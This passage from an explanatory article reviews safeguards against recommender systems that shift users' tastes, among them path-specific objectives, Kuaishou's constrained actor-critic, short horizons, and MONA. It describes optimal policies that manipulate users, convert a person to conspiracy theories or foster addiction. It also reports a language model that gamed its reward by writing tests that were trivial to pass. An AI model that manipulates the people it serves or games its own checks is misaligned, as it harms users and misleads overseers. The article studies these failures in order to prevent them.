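where B is a total budget for influence. The paper has no experiment and leaves the baseline, the distance measure and both limits open. A service would also have to apply the limit person by person. If it averaged over all its users, a policy that moved half of them to the left and half to the right could leave Δ at zero.

### Leaving out reward that flows through the user

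Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, don't penalize changes in the user. They remove the reward for causing them. Their method starts from a diagram of causes, which for a recommender could look like this:

recommendation → tastes → later clicks

recommendation → loyalty → later clicks

A system has an incentive to control whatever lies on a path from its action to its reward, which here includes users' tastes and loyalty. Farquhar and colleagues call tastes "delicate" because it is hard to say which tastes a reward should favor, and changing them on purpose can easily do harm. They consider it fair to build loyalty through good service.

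Training then cuts the arrow from the recommendation to tastes. For a recommendation a, the policy receives the score

U(a, Z_ā)

where ā is some default recommendation and Z_ā stands for the tastes the user would have developed after it. Loyalty responds to a as usual.

In the earlier example, a right-wing article irritates a left-wing reader into clicking more. At γ = 0.9, ordinary training slightly favored that article, by 4.06 to 4.00. With the arrow cut, the extra clicks no longer count, so the right-wing article is worth only 3.70 and loses at every discount factor.

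The policy can still respond to changes it wasn't trained to cause. In a toy test, an agent could reach a melting ice cream sooner by pushing a person off the path. With ordinary training, the agent learned to push the person. With the path-specific objective, it took the longer route, but it used the shortcut if the person was already out of the way.

Z_ā is hard to estimate. Beyond a single step, even a randomized experiment can't measure the score, because no real person has both the loyalty that one recommendation produced and the tastes that another would have produced. Designers therefore need a simulator or further assumptions. They can simulate a default policy, use a rule for how tastes usually develop, or hold tastes at their present values.

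Farquhar and colleagues tried all three in the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had built. Each version slowed the drift in users' interests but did not stop it, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15 percent more training time. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users become more interested in whatever they see. Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the system's side effects are harmless, a condition the researchers call stability. This condition fails if, for example, the articles a person finds most interesting today also happen to radicalize them.

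*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that it can be unclear which diagram correctly describes a training setup. For retention, it is unclear whether the diagram should treat loyalty as a fair target. If it does, and people open an app out of a habit they regret, the policy is free to strengthen that habit.

### Constraints on other responses

Kuaishou has put a different safeguard into production. Cai, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*, maximize cumulative watch time while setting minimum levels for other responses:

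maximize E[V₁(s)], subject to E[Vᵢ(s)] ≥ Cᵢ for i = 2, …, m

Here V₁ is the expected cumulative watch time, every other Vᵢ is the expected cumulative amount of a response such as shares, and Cᵢ is the minimum required of that Vᵢ.

The algorithm doesn't enforce these minimums directly. In the first stage, it trains a separate policy for each of the other responses. In the second, it trains the watch-time policy but keeps it close to those policies. With only one other policy, π₂, the solution is

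π(a | s) ∝ π₂(a | s) exp(A / λ)

where A is how much more watch time video a brings than expected, and λ sets the strength of the constraint. Suppose π₂ gives one video a probability of 0.4 and another 0.2, and A is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. With λ = 1, the second gets more weight, 0.54 to 0.40. With λ = 10, the first does, 0.40 to 0.22.

The live test trained each policy for a couple of days and then compared it with Kuaishou's supervised ranker for one day:

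| Policy | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One combined reward | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
| Interactions only (first stage) | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
| Two-stage method | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

The researchers treat changes of 0.1 percent in watch time and 1 percent in interactions as significant, as a rule of thumb. By that standard, the two-stage method raised watch time without a clear loss elsewhere. The test was too short to show any effect on habits.

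The constraints keep one kind of engagement from crowding out the others, but they don't necessarily protect users. A video that makes people angry may get more watch time, comments and shares, and so satisfy every minimum. A policy could even meet a minimum more easily by changing users so that they share more.

An offline experiment included a signal closer to welfare, a button for marking a video as hated. Based on an estimate from logs, the two-stage method reduced use of the button by 19 percent and increased watch time by 2.2 percent compared with imitating the old policy. A competing method that gave watch time no priority reduced use of the button by 57 percent, but also reduced watch time by 7.4 percent. The reported results of the live test don't include this signal.

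The same formula would work with predicted survey answers instead of shares. This would bring the constraint closer to what people value, although the policy may already have changed the people who answer.

### Short horizons by design

A company could also keep the horizon short on purpose, so that the policy has no later reward to gain from changing anyone. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyze what this achieves. In their model, a person's state of mind θ_t determines how they judge each recommendation, and the recommendations can change θ_t. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning on clicks in effect maximizes

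Σ R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t)

because each click reflects the person's state of mind at that moment.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. The first one the system shows him scores −100 but converts him, and each later one scores 100. Converting Bob produces a net gain only from the third step, so a system with a horizon of one step doesn't convert him. Carroll and colleagues also prove more generally that if influence can't be undone and the changed person yields a higher average reward in the long run, influencing the person is optimal once the horizon is long enough.

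A short horizon thus rules out plans that need several steps and keeps the system from gaining by changing a person slowly. But if Bob already believes in conspiracy theories, the myopic system keeps recommending them to him. It also doesn't account for later harms, such as the disillusionment that follows clickbait. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical service that lengthens its horizon to get rid of clickbait, with the result that the system can learn to make users addicted. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to prevent all unwanted influence.

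A system may also be less myopic than it looks. Suppose a ranker always shows the video with the highest predicted session watch time, and engineers keep retraining it on the results. Each round of retraining is a step of policy iteration. Carroll and colleagues show that, with accurate predictions and stable user behavior, the ranker approaches the same policy that reinforcement learning would find. Its real horizon is therefore that of the longest-term metric it predicts, and by this reasoning Pinterest's rankers are not myopic.

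Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep foresight while training myopically. Their method maximizes only

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The policy learns plans that make sense to the overseer, and later rewards never reinforce a plan that nobody understands. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

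Farquhar and colleagues didn't test MONA on recommenders, where it would have a serious drawback. Approval of an action can't depend on what happened afterward, so a service couldn't base it on whether that user came back. At Spotify, an overseer would have had to guess which podcasts people would keep playing. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step exploits. The researchers give the example of a chatbot that tells users what they want to hear, and the counterpart in a feed would be clickbait.

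### Which changes are legitimate

A common objection to all these remedies is that they move the hard question without answering it. Someone still has to choose the safe path, the delicate part of the user, the minimums or the overseer. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 analysis largely supports the objection. They compare eight objectives, which differ in whose judgment counts, and find a weakness in each:

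| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | The person at the start | Can block growth and lock in old views |
| Natural shifts | The person they would have become without the system | Can't help people improve on that path |
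| Constrained | The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic | The person now, for one step | Permits clickbait |
| Privileged | One version that the designer considers right | The designer must choose it |
| Unanimous | Every version the person could become | Often permits only doing nothing |

The unanimous objective, called ParetoUD, allows a policy only if every possible version of the person would rate it at least as highly as having no system.

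Better mathematics won't settle the choice because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, changing the story behind an example can reverse people's intuitions while the formulas stay the same. In another of their examples, an app nudges a tired person to exercise, and the person then becomes energized and wants the nudges. Like the conspiracy feed, the app overrides someone's present wishes and gets their approval afterwards, but many people would welcome it.

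One response is to look at why a preference changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that a system can't decide which changes to follow without understanding what caused them. This helps when someone has learned a fact or corrected a mistake. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that it doesn't cover cases where values drift or a person deliberately takes up new ones, because the new preferences are no better informed than the old.

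This objection applies just as much to a recommender without safeguards, because any recommender requires a judgment about which changes to users are acceptable. Training a system only on engagement means accepting any change in a person that increases clicks, which is a poor standard. A company can also act on clear cases without a complete theory. It could ask people in advance which changes they would welcome, ask again months later, and restrict policies that cause changes people reject both times. People who object at first and approve later, like Bob, would remain a hard case.

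### What runs in deployed recommenders

Kuaishou's constrained actor-critic is the only one of these methods known to run in a deployed recommender, and its constraints concern engagement. The preference-shift penalty and the path-specific objective have been tested only in simulation. Short horizons are common in practice, but the reasons Pinterest and Netflix gave for simpler training did not include protecting users from influence.

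Commercial pressure probably explains part of this. A company that adopted the penalty would give up engagement to prevent a harm that its usual metrics don't record. A company would give up much less by predicting shifts without penalizing them. It could run the prediction on each new policy before launch, check it against how users' choices change in the A/B test, and have people review any policy that shifts tastes unusually far.
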